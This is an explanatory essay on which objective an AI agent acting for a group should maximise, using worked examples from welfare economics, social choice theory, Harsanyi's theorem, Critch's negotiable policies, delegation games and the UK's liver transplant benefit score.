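# What an AI agent acting for a group should maximise

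## The agent, the group and the candidate objectives

An AI agent is a software system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Often one person or firm sets the goal, and the agent succeeds if they get what they wanted. Other agents act for a group, such as the tenants of a building, the patients on a waiting list or the residents of a town. Members of a group want different things, and most decisions benefit some more than others. An agent acting for a group needs an objective function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, so that it can look for the outcome with the highest score.

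Most of the candidate objectives come from long-standing debates in welfare economics, which ranks policies by how well off they leave people, and social choice theory, which studies mathematically how to combine many people's preferences or welfare into a single ranking. Welfare here means how well a person's life goes for that person, whatever theory of well-being one holds. Utilitarian objectives add up everyone's welfare, altruistic objectives count other people's good alongside or instead of the operator's own, and cost-benefit objectives add up gains and losses in money. These objectives can lead to different choices even in a group of three people.

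### Serving the operator and serving everyone affected

The word "agent" has an older use in economics, where it means someone who carries out a task on behalf of a principal, the person or body that delegated it. The classic problem is that human agents have their own goals, so the principal has to design pay and penalties that align their goals with its own. The builders of an AI system supply the goal themselves, so their problem is instead to decide what it should be.

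In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out that much writing on this problem never specifies whose goal is at issue. They distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A directly aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects anyone else. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

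In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system for a social network and sets it to maximise the time users spend there. It works, but it also makes the users more politically polarised. The kind of failure depends on how Mark responds, even though the code and the polarisation are the same either way. If the polarisation dismays him, direct alignment has failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on regardless, the system is doing what its operator wants and the failure is a social one.

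The difference between the two standards is externalities, meaning uncompensated effects on people who did not agree to them. Korinek and Balwit accept some externalities. They hold that a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may still be worth having, provided that the calculation gave the losses the weight society would give them.

That still leaves open who belongs to the group. If two corporations compete through their AI systems, an agent that serves one firm's workers, shareholders and suppliers is socially aligned at the level of that firm, although every customer it wins is a loss to the other. Korinek and Balwit count it as aligned at the level of the whole society too, since most societies permit competition that benefits consumers and stays within the law. Someone has to decide who belongs to the group before anyone can add up its members' interests.

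As a benchmark, they imagine a society that has a complete ranking of all the options and operates the AI system itself. In that society, serving the operator is the same as serving everyone. No real society is like this, but the benchmark shows that even a perfectly obedient agent whose principal is the whole group needs a formula for what to maximise.

### A clinic or a road

Suppose an agent decides for Ana, Ben and Cleo, who earn $10,000, $20,000 and $100,000 a year. An outside donor offers a grant that will pay for either a clinic or a road, which cost the same. The agent may also leave the grant unspent. The clinic is worth $1,000 to Ana, $500 to Ben and nothing to Cleo. The road is worth $4,000 to Cleo and nothing to the others. "Worth" here means willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get the clinic or the road.

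The cost-benefit total is the easiest objective to compute:

B = b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ

Here bᵢ is the change's value to person i in money, negative for anyone who loses by it. The sum leaves out the construction cost because it is the same for both projects and the donor pays it. The clinic scores $1,500 and the road $4,000, so an agent with this objective builds the road. Economists usually defend this objective by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

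The usual way to get from money to welfare is through utility, a number that represents a person's welfare or preferences. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, stresses that the basic concept puts no restriction on what people care about, and that economists assume self-centred preferences mostly because it keeps the analysis simple. The example also assumes self-centred preferences, and sets each person's utility equal to the natural logarithm of their income. The marginal utility of money, the extra utility from one more dollar, is then one divided by income, so an extra dollar adds ten times as much utility for Ana as for Cleo.

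If Ana would pay at most $1,000 for the clinic, then having the clinic and $9,000 is as good for her as having no clinic and $10,000. So the clinic adds ln(10,000) − ln(9,000) = 0.105 to her utility. By the same reasoning, it adds ln(20,000) − ln(19,500) = 0.025 to Ben's, and the road adds ln(100,000) − ln(96,000) = 0.041 to Cleo's.

A formula that turns everyone's utilities into one score is a social welfare function. The best known is the utilitarian sum, with equal weights:

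W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

On this score the clinic brings 0.131 and the road 0.041, so the decision changes from the road to the clinic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* makes clear, a sum of utilities does not depend on how unequally utility is distributed. It favours poorer people such as Ana only because, and only as far as, an extra dollar does more for them. If utility rose in a straight line with income, the sum would reduce to total income and the road would win again.

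Economists often use a family of utility functions in which marginal utility falls as income to the power −η. When η is 0, every dollar counts the same, and when η is 1, utility is the logarithm of income. In the example, the choice switches from road to clinic at an η of about 0.46, where an extra dollar does roughly 2.9 times as much for Ana as for Cleo. Choosing the clinic therefore does not require logarithmic utility, but it does require judging that a dollar matters a good deal more to Ana than to Cleo, which is partly a judgement of value.

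An analyst who wants to stay with money can build the same judgement in as distributional weights, factors that make a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer person:

B* = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

Logarithmic utility implies weights of 10 for Ana, 5 for Ben and 1 for Cleo. With these weights, the clinic scores 12,500 and the road 4,000. The ratio between these scores is close to the ratio between the two options' utility totals, but not exactly the same, because marginal utility changes a little over a sum as large as $1,000. Leaving the weights out is still a choice of weights, because it sets them all to 1.

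The problem in the three-person group also arises in real policy analysis. Manski's earlier draft of *What is the General Welfare?* (2025) discusses a review article by Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael on cost-benefit analysis in criminal justice. They acknowledge that the method gives more weight to richer people's welfare, because willingness to pay rises with income, and that it can recommend moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. They still defend it as a main input to policy and propose a separate study of equity alongside it. Manski objects that they never explain how to combine the two studies into a decision. This objection is more serious for an AI agent, because an official can use judgement to weigh two reports, but a program that maximises a score needs an explicit rule for combining them.

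Other social welfare functions look at the same utilities differently. The worst-off rule, or maximin, ignores everyone except the person at the bottom:

W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Ana is the worst off whatever the agent builds, and only the clinic helps her, so maximin picks the clinic. It also ranks building the road and doing nothing equally, because neither changes anything for Ana. A refinement called leximin fixes this by breaking ties with the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Economists associate maximin with the philosopher John Rawls, although he meant his principle to apply to what he called primary goods, such as income and rights, rather than to utility. Prioritarian rules lie between maximin and the sum. They raise each person's welfare to some power between 0 and 1 before adding, so a gain counts for more the worse off a person is to begin with.

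The product rule comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. It multiplies people's gains over the situation in which they reach no agreement, with utilities d₁ to dₙ:

N = (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Maximising the product of the gains does not settle the choice between the two projects. Cleo gains nothing from the clinic and Ana and Ben gain nothing from the road, so both products are zero. It does give an answer if the agent may draw lots. When the clinic has probability p, the expected gains are 0.105p, 0.025p and 0.041(1 − p). Their product is proportional to p²(1 − p), which is highest at p = 2/3. Oddly, the sizes of the gains don't affect this answer, so the clinic's probability would still be 2/3 if Cleo's utilities were multiplied by a million.

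Now suppose that Cleo runs the agent. An altruistic objective counts the good of people other than the agent or its operator, for their sake. One simple form adds their utilities to the operator's own at a discount:

A = u(operator) + α × (the sum of everyone else's utilities)

At α = 0 the agent serves Cleo's interests alone, and at α = 1 the formula is the utilitarian sum. The clinic scores higher when α is above about 0.31, because 0.131α then exceeds 0.041. Some altruistic objectives go further than the utilitarian sum and leave out the operator's utility.

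Under direct alignment, Cleo's agent gives Ana and Ben only as much consideration as she does. If she gives her neighbours a weight of 0.2, which is below the threshold, the agent serves her perfectly by building the road. Building the clinic would maximise the utilitarian sum, but it would fail Cleo by going against her wishes.

The last objective is to keep spending as low as possible. This aim is familiar in budgeting, though no philosopher has defended it. Both projects cost money, so the agent builds neither and the donor keeps the grant.

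| Objective | Clinic | Road | Neither | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit total | $1,500 | $4,000 | $0 | Road |
| Utilitarian sum (gain) | 0.131 | 0.041 | 0 | Clinic |
| Maximin (gain to Ana) | 0.105 | 0 | 0 | Clinic |
| Nash product of gains | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Cleo's agent, α = 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.041 | 0 | Road |
| Cleo's agent, α = 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.041 | 0 | Clinic |
| Lowest expense | one grant | one grant | no spending | Neither |

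An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can become better off without somebody becoming worse off. The clinic and the road are both Pareto optimal. Only the expense-minimiser's choice, leaving the grant unspent, is not, because the clinic would help Ana and Ben without making Cleo worse off. Members of the group can disagree about whether to choose the clinic or the road, but none of them has a reason to prefer leaving the grant unspent.

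### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Adding 0.105 for Ana to 0.025 for Ben and comparing the total with 0.041 for Cleo requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines a utilitarian welfare function as one that specifies personal welfares that are comparable between people and then sums them. Many economists have doubted that such comparisons can be made. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that they are value judgements and not science, and Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that adding one person's utility to another's seemed to make no sense.

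Cleo's choices would be the same if her utility were 4 times the logarithm of her income, since multiplying by a positive number changes none of her preferences, even among gambles. But the road would then add 0.163 to the sum and beat the clinic. Any multiplier above 3.2, the reciprocal of the 0.31 threshold, is enough. An agent that gives Ana and Ben a weight of 0.3 therefore builds the road, and so does one that weighs all three people equally but assumes that money matters 3.3 times as much to Cleo as her income suggests. An auditor who sees only the decision cannot tell whether the agent is biased towards Cleo or believes that money matters more to her.

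Asking people to rank the options would avoid these comparisons, but rankings leave out how much each person gains. The clinic wins a vote between the two projects by two to one, and it would have won by the same margin had it been worth only a dollar each to Ana and Ben. With three options, voting may not identify a best one. If one person ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A and the last C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785.

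Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern statement: with more than two alternatives, no rule that works from individual rankings can satisfy five conditions together. The rule must accept any rankings people might have; it must always produce a ranking, perhaps with ties but never a cycle; it must put x above y whenever everybody strictly prefers x; there must be no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group always shares; and the group's ranking of x and y must depend only on how individuals rank those two. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person feels does not remove the impossibility if one person's strength of feeling still can't be compared with another's. Allowing comparisons between people does remove it. Maximin needs only comparisons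 of level (Ana is worse off than Ben), and the utilitarian sum needs only comparisons of gains and losses (the clinic does more for Ana than the road does for Cleo). Given those comparisons, each meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities.

So the theorem rules out only methods that rely on rankings alone, and the agent's designers must justify the comparisons that other methods need. Korinek and Balwit overstate the theorem when they present it as covering every way of combining preferences short of dictatorship, and infer that the complete social ranking of their benchmark is generally out of reach. Their fallback is still useful. They call a system socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings on which society generally agrees, and they accept that such agreement leaves many choices open. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, this standard forbids only wasting the grant.

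Comparing people's welfare does not single out one rule either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports a 1978 theorem by Deschamps and Gevers for the case in which both levels and gains of welfare can be compared between people. They add mild conditions to Arrow's, including that the rule treats people alike and that the person who will be best off whichever option is chosen does not always get their way. The only rules that meet all these conditions are leximin and rules that agree with the utilitarian sum except perhaps when totals tie. Choosing between them is an ethical question, and some of the best support for the sum comes from John Harsanyi's theorem about choice under risk.

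How to compare different people's welfare depends on what we take welfare to be. If it is a feeling that only the person who has it can observe, comparisons are hard to justify. If it is the satisfaction of preferences, an obvious method is to score each person's best available option 1 and their worst 0. But this method counts someone content with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether that is fair. In the example, the method scores the clinic 2 and the road 1. It gives Ben's $500 interest the same weight as Cleo's $4,000 interest, so the agent is again just counting votes.

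Health services settle the matter by convention. Health economists measure outcomes in quality-adjusted life years, on a scale that sets death at 0 and a year in perfect health at 1 for everybody. The body that advises Britain's National Health Service on which treatments to fund uses average values from research that asked people to choose between hypothetical states of health. Manski has reservations about the assumptions behind the scale but finds it remarkable that an actual planner makes large decisions using an empirically based form of utilitarian analysis. The convention treats a year of perfect health as worth the same to everyone without proving that it is. Because this decision is public, people can at least see and dispute it.

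Whether comparisons of welfare between people are strictly necessary is disputed. Baccelli (2022) argues in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* that social choice theorists have refuted the claim that they are necessary, read narrowly, but that a revised version survives. Grading shows why one might think so. If people grade options as good, acceptable or terrible, ranking the options by their median grade meets Arrow's conditions without any measure of how strongly people feel. But this works only if everyone means the same thing by "good", so the method still compares people through the shared meaning of the grades. If people may set very different thresholds for the same grade, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

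### The right objective and the right measurement

Philosophers sometimes remove the outcomes that violate somebody's rights, then maximise over the rest. This has obvious appeal for a machine, but Manski observes that writers who take this approach commonly list several rights without saying which takes priority when they conflict. An agent would need that order specified. Whatever form the objective takes, somebody has to choose it, and economists mostly choose it themselves. Nobody has told them society's welfare function, so they conjecture one, taking into account what they can solve. Manski, who has worked with such functions for years, worries that they are often far from what people actually prefer.

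An agent can also measure the objective badly, even when everyone accepts that objective. Suppose the town council tells the agent to maximise the sum of utilities, but the only data available are from a survey of willingness to pay. The agent adds up the survey amounts and builds the road. Those amounts were a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, and they were a poor proxy because incomes were so unequal. Ana can accept the council's aim, show that the survey does not measure it, and ask the agent to redo the sum with incomes taken into account.

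Now suppose the council chose the money total on purpose, knowing what it would mean for Ana. The agent builds the same road from the same survey, but this time it has measured exactly what its instructions named. Better data will not help Ana, so she has to persuade the council that its objective is wrong.

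## A machine with several owners

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo buy a machine together and want it to act for all three. They have to choose its objective before they switch it on, and each will pay only for a machine that takes their own interests into account. A theorem from 1955 shows that if the owners accept certain conditions on how to rank risky options, the machine must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

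### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. Most real actions are lotteries, since a clinic can open late and a road can flood. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice among lotteries, sets four conditions on a ranking. It must cover every pair of lotteries, and it must contain no cycles. Mixing the same chance of some third lottery into two others must not change which is better. And no outcome may be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

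Anyone whose ranking meets these demands chooses as if they gave each outcome a number and preferred the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and find them by asking about gambles. Suppose Ben's worst outcome has a utility of 0 and his best has a utility of 1. If he is indifferent between getting the clinic for certain and a lottery with a 30% chance of his best outcome and a 70% chance of his worst, the clinic has a utility of 0.3 for him.

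The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, applied this theory to the group as well as to its members. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his theorem for a fixed, finite set of people and a finite set of outcomes. It has three conditions:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
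- The group's ranking satisfies them too.
- If everyone finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, so does the group. If, in addition, someone finds A strictly better, so does the group.

The last is a Pareto condition, and it applies before anyone knows how the lotteries will turn out. Now take any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function uᵢ for each person. There are then positive weights wᵢ such that the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of

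U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Harsanyi's original condition was weaker and required only that the group be indifferent whenever all its members are. This condition still gives a weighted sum, but some weights may be zero or negative.

The grant example shows where the adding comes from. Suppose the donor might pay for both projects. In one lottery, a coin toss decides between both projects and neither, and in another it decides between the clinic and the road. Ana and Ben, who care only about the clinic, have a 50% chance of getting it in either lottery, and Cleo has the same chance of getting the road. Each of them is indifferent between the lotteries, so the group must be too. The group's utility for a lottery is the average of its utilities for the outcomes, so its utilities for "both" and "neither" must have the same sum as its utilities for "clinic" and "road". If "neither" scores 0, doing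 both projects is worth the sum of what each is worth alone. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the theorem from swaps like this one, with fruit in its examples.

There is also a geometric proof, which is easiest to picture with two owners. Each lottery is a point on a sheet of paper, with one owner's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. Both owners are indifferent between lotteries that share a point, so by the Pareto condition the group is too. We can therefore draw the group's utility as a single height above the page at each point. A coin toss between two lotteries lies halfway between their points, and by expected utility theory its height is halfway between their heights. The same holds, in proportion, for every other probability. This means the surface cannot bend, so it is a plane, and the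 equation of a plane is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. The constant never affects a choice. The weights are positive because the Pareto condition makes the plane slope upwards in both directions.

The Nash product from the previous section fails the condition on the group's ranking. It scored a lottery with a 2/3 chance of the clinic above either project for certain, and under expected utility theory a lottery can never be better than all of its possible outcomes. Some people take this as a reason to doubt the condition. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that if only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin may be fairer than handing it to one of them. If a sum of utilities rates the two possible results equally, it cannot rate the coin toss higher than either.

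*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) finds that a group that violates the Pareto condition only slightly will still have a rule close to a weighted sum.

### Weights, scales and amounts of welfare

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but gives no way to choose them. Utilities derived from gambles also have no natural unit, as Cleo's multiplier showed in the grant example, so "equal weights" means nothing until the owners have chosen a scale for each person's utilities. Greaves accepts that, for this reason, the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

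Karni and Weymark (2024) build on Harsanyi's theorem to support relative utilitarianism, which scores each person's options from 0 to 1. In the grant example, this method amounted to counting votes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. This puts everyone on the same scale, but it assumes that levels of welfare can be compared between people. Harsanyi's other well-known argument, about an observer with an equal chance of becoming anyone in the group, relies on a similar assumption, because the observer must be able to compare being Ana with a clinic to being Cleo with a road.

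Owners can also bargain over the weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) points out that a machine can be Pareto optimal even if it serves one owner and ignores the other, so the owners will want more than Pareto optimality. Each owner has a fallback, perhaps a cheaper machine of their own, and has no reason to accept weights that leave them worse off than they would be with that fallback.

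Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which John Weymark later made precise. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility represents how someone ranks gambles, and the theorem doesn't tie it to how much welfare they have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare two outcomes with the same total welfare, one in which two people have 5 units each and one in which they have 10 and 0. If people are cautious about risks to their welfare, so that each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, total utility is 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one. The resulting rule is prioritarian, even though all of Harsanyi's conditions hold.

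Suppose a machine has worked out 0-to-1 utility scales for Ana and Ben from their choices among gambles. Welfare runs from 0 to 100 for both. Ana is cautious about risk, and her utility is the square root of welfare/100. Ben is neutral about risk, so his utility is welfare/100. Both are at 0, and the machine can give one of them 25 units of welfare. Ana's utility would rise by 0.5 and Ben's by 0.25, so the machine gives the units to Ana. It is hard to see why disliking gambles should give her the stronger claim.

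Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount that Sen judged Harsanyi's result to be "primarily a representation theorem", and that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to agree without looking much further. Harsanyi replied that if individual and social choices both follow expected utility theory, people who refuse to call these utilities welfare are only disguising their utilitarianism.

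The philosopher John Broome offers a better reply. Perhaps we can say which of two lives is better without any prior notion of how much better. If so, we can define amounts of welfare through gambles, and the sum of utilities is then a sum of welfare. Greaves defends Harsanyi along similar lines. She compares welfare to the size of a box, where "twice as big" might refer to the length of its edges, the area of its faces or its volume. Choosing one of these makes the phrase precise, and she thinks Harsanyi did the same for "well-being".

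Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think their proposal settles the matter. Another way to measure welfare, due to Franz Alt, asks people to rank changes, such as whether moving from A to B is a bigger improvement than moving from C to D. A separate theorem by Harvey leads to a weighted sum of these utilities. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves that if both theorems hold in the same society, Alt's utilities and those found from gambles must coincide for every person, which is a demanding condition because the two measures are so different.

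Sen is right that the step from utility to welfare needs its own argument. A town council needs that argument if it tells its agent to maximise welfare, but owners who only want a machine that respects their choices among gambles do not.

### Owners who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem applies when everyone assigns the same probabilities to what might happen. Critch, and then Critch and Russell in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), asked what happens when the owners' probabilities differ. Before the machine starts, the owners choose a policy, a rule that picks an action for every possible history of observations and earlier actions. Each owner judges a policy by its expected utility, calculated from their own probabilities and utilities. They know one another's beliefs and still disagree. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy raises one owner's expected utility without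 lowering another's.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each expects 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

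No fixed weights produce that policy. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r) and splitting it scores 20. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot splits it if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives it all to Bob if r is lower and all to Alice if r is higher. Critch and Russell also check the ties at 1/3 and 2/3, where at least one owner still expects less than 27.

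The correct rule comes from looking at the policy as a whole. By the same geometry as before, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂] for some starting weights, where each expectation uses that owner's own beliefs. An owner's expected utility is a sum over possible histories, and each term is the probability the owner gives that history multiplied by the utility they expect if it happens. The machine can therefore maximise the total one history at a time. After observations o₁ to oₜ, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

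w₁ × P₁(o₁…oₜ) × E₁[u₁ | history, a] + w₂ × P₂(o₁…oₜ) × E₂[u₂ | history, a]

Here Pⱼ(o₁…oₜ) is the probability that owner j's original beliefs gave to those observations, given the actions the machine took. The expectations assume that the machine will keep following the rule. So each owner's weight changes with every new observation:

new weight of owner j = old weight × the probability owner j gave to the new observation

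Only the ratio between the weights matters. If the owners always agree on the probabilities, the ratio never changes and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's. The update has the same algebra as Bayes' rule for revising beliefs, but it also changes how much weight the machine gives each owner's interests.

Dana and Eli own a robot that runs a greenhouse. It records whether each of two days is wet or dry, then divides a crop that the weather does not affect. Their utilities are the same as in the cake example. Dana gives each day an 80% chance of being wet and Eli gives it 40%, and both treat the days as independent. They start with equal weights. A wet first day makes the ratio of Dana's weight to Eli's 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1. A second wet day doubles it to 4 to 1. A dry second day instead multiplies the 2 to 1 ratio by 0.2/0.6, which lowers it to 2 to 3.

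| Weather | Dana's probability | Eli's probability | Dana's share of the weight | Crop goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, wet | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.8 | Dana |
| Wet, dry | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.4 | Both, half each |
| Dry, wet | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.4 | Both, half each |
| Dry, dry | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.1 | Eli |

Dana expects 0.64 × 30 + 0.32 × 20 = 25.6 by her own beliefs, and Eli expects 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4 by his. Both prefer this to the 20 they would get from always splitting the crop.

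### Whether to sign

Critch argues that the owners would choose the rule themselves, because rejecting it means passing up a bet that both of them want. He is thinking of companies and states that might otherwise build competing AI systems, and he hopes a shared system will attract them more if each expects to gain from being right.

But the gains in the greenhouse exist only because Dana and Eli disagree. Splitting the crop always yields a total utility of 40, while giving it all to one person yields 30, so anyone with a single forecast expects the bet to lower the total. If Eli's forecast is correct, Dana's true expectation is 14.4 and the expected total is 34.8. Greaves reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say about their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts deserve less deference. On this view, agreement between Dana and Eli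 carries little weight when it rests on forecasts that cannot both be right.

The losses can also become extreme. Suppose the robot runs for thirty days and 24 of them are wet, just as Dana predicted. Her weight is then about 23,000 times Eli's, so his interests barely affect what the robot does. An owner who gave zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all influence. Even if Eli is a poor forecaster, he needs food just as much. A machine could learn to rely on Dana's forecasts without giving Eli's welfare less weight, but Critch's rule doesn't allow this. Under the rule, the machine even keeps using Eli's own beliefs to judge what would be good for him.

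Critch acknowledges that the rule assumes the owners have already learned what they can from each other. If Bob has observed things that Alice has not, she should want to know about them before she bets, and she might trade some of her weight for the information. Critch and Russell add that the loser must be willing to keep to the contract after the bet is settled.

Owners may also have reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose Eli still expects a 40% chance of rain but tells the robot 60%. After two wet days, Dana's share of the weight is now 0.64, just below two-thirds, so the robot splits the crop instead of giving it all to her. After two dry days, Eli still gets everything. His expected utility rises from 20.4 to 23.6, while Dana's falls from 25.6 to 19.2, which is less than she would get from always splitting.

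For two companies with good forecasters and separate fallbacks, the rule looks like a reasonable contract. It suits a town much less well, because many residents never agreed to bet and those with the least information would tend to lose influence. A town would do better to fix the weights and give its machine a single forecast, which brings back Harsanyi's sum. The town then has to decide whose forecast to use. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes work in which the group keeps a set of beliefs. Under a weaker Pareto condition, that set contains only mixtures of members' beliefs.

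### Learning from several people, and separate machines

So far the machine has known everyone's utilities, which is rarely true in practice. In an assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what it is, and learns about it from what the person does. A multi-principal assistance game has one robot and several people, who may try to mislead it. Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues studied such games in 2020. In one version, people first do some work for themselves, which reveals what they value, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. To mislead the robot, a person has to spend effort on things they want less. The researchers found settings in which honesty is each person's best strategy, provided that people earn a large enough part of their reward through their own work.

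Owners who cannot agree on a shared machine may each get their own. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies this arrangement. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beach road, but if both cars take the same route, each loses 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Each car scores higher on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. If one took the beach road, the average would be 4. The passengers therefore do worse on average than they could, even if each car's score matches its passenger's wishes exactly.

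Their measure of collective alignment shows how much such agents want the same things. It puts each agent's utilities on a common scale and measures how far they are from the group's combined utilities, giving more weight to agents with stronger preferences. The result is 1 only if all the agents have identical preferences. With the scaling from their experiments, the two cars score about 0.35.

Sourbut and colleagues found that in randomly generated games with about ten outcomes, the principals' average welfare rose with collective alignment. It also rose when each agent's preferences matched its principal's more closely and when the agents were more capable, individually and together. Alignment mattered more than capability in these small games and was easier to estimate from limited observations.

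Even agents that share their principals' preferences and cooperate perfectly may not maximise the principals' total welfare. They are only guaranteed to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. If one agent's utilities run from 0 to 100 and another's from 0 to 1, the pair can maximise their own total by favouring the first agent's principal, even if both principals have equally strong preferences. For the agents to maximise the principals' total as well, their utilities need to have the same relative sizes as the principals'.

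## Liver transplants allocated by predicted benefit

Adding up people's welfare requires a common scale, and a health service can use survival time. Since March 2018, an algorithm in the United Kingdom has ranked patients for many donated livers by how much longer it predicts each would live with the liver than without it. A month of life counts the same for every patient, rich or poor. The rule is close to the utilitarian sum, with survival time in place of utility.

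### From three goals to one score

The algorithm is part of the National Liver Offering Scheme, run by NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that oversees organ donation. British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026) reports that 584 adults were on the active waiting list at the end of March 2025. Before the scheme, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need.

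According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the service considered giving each liver to the sickest patient, to the patient likely to live longest after the operation, or to the patient whose life the liver would lengthen most. The sickest patients may not live long after a transplant, and those who would live longest afterwards may not need one yet. The service chose the third option as a balance between the other two.

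*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) reports the tests behind this choice. Researchers built one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated who in a separate group of patients would have received livers under each goal, and the benefit rule did best when they counted deaths on the list and years of life. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains that the UK judges such schemes by survival from the day a patient joins the list. If it counted only from the day of the operation, a scheme could improve its figures by avoiding the sickest patients.

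NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the procedure for livers from adult donors who died after brain death. Patients whose livers have suddenly failed come first, followed by several other priority groups. If none of them takes the liver, the algorithm chooses at random between two lists. With a probability of 10% it picks a list for less common conditions, where whoever has waited longest comes first. Otherwise it picks the main list, for people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. It leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg, applies rules about blood groups, and calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each remaining patient:

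score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood test results and any tumours, and 6 about the donor and the match. A patient's score therefore changes with every liver. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, though the surgeon can turn it down.

Doctors still choose the recipients of many other livers, including most of those from donors whose hearts had stopped. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, surgeons carried out about 6,600 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, about 2,400 of them with livers offered to named patients on the main list.

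Giving each liver to the patient with the highest score maximises the predicted gain from that liver, but not necessarily the total gain from all livers. The second half of the formula treats a patient who misses this liver as if they will never get one, yet 61% of the adults who joined the list in 2023/24 had a transplant within a year. Some patients could safely wait for the next liver, but the score has no term for that.

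### The five-year limit

Both predictions stop after five years. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient charities explain that the service had no longer-term data when it designed the score, and argue that the limit makes the score underestimate the benefit to younger people.

Suppose Freya is 30 and George is 60. With a transplant, Freya would live another 35 years on average and George another 15. Without one, each would live another 2 years on average. The transplant would therefore add 33 years to Freya's life and 13 to George's, a difference of 20 years.

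To apply the limit, suppose also that each person's risk of death stays constant over time. Someone with an average of m years left can then expect to live m(1 − e^(−5/m)) of the next five years. With a transplant, Freya can expect 56 of the 60 months and George 51. Without one, each can expect 22. Their scores are the differences, 34 months for Freya and 29 for George, so the limit reduces her advantage from 20 years to 5 months.

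A modest difference in illness can outweigh that. If George were sick enough to live only one year on average without a transplant, his score would rise to 39 months and he would get the liver.

| | Freya | George | George, if sicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average years gained over a lifetime | 33 | 13 | 14 |
| Months lived in the next five years, with a transplant | 56 | 51 | 51 |
| Months lived in the next five years, without one | 22 | 22 | 12 |
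| Score in months | 34 | 29 | 39 |

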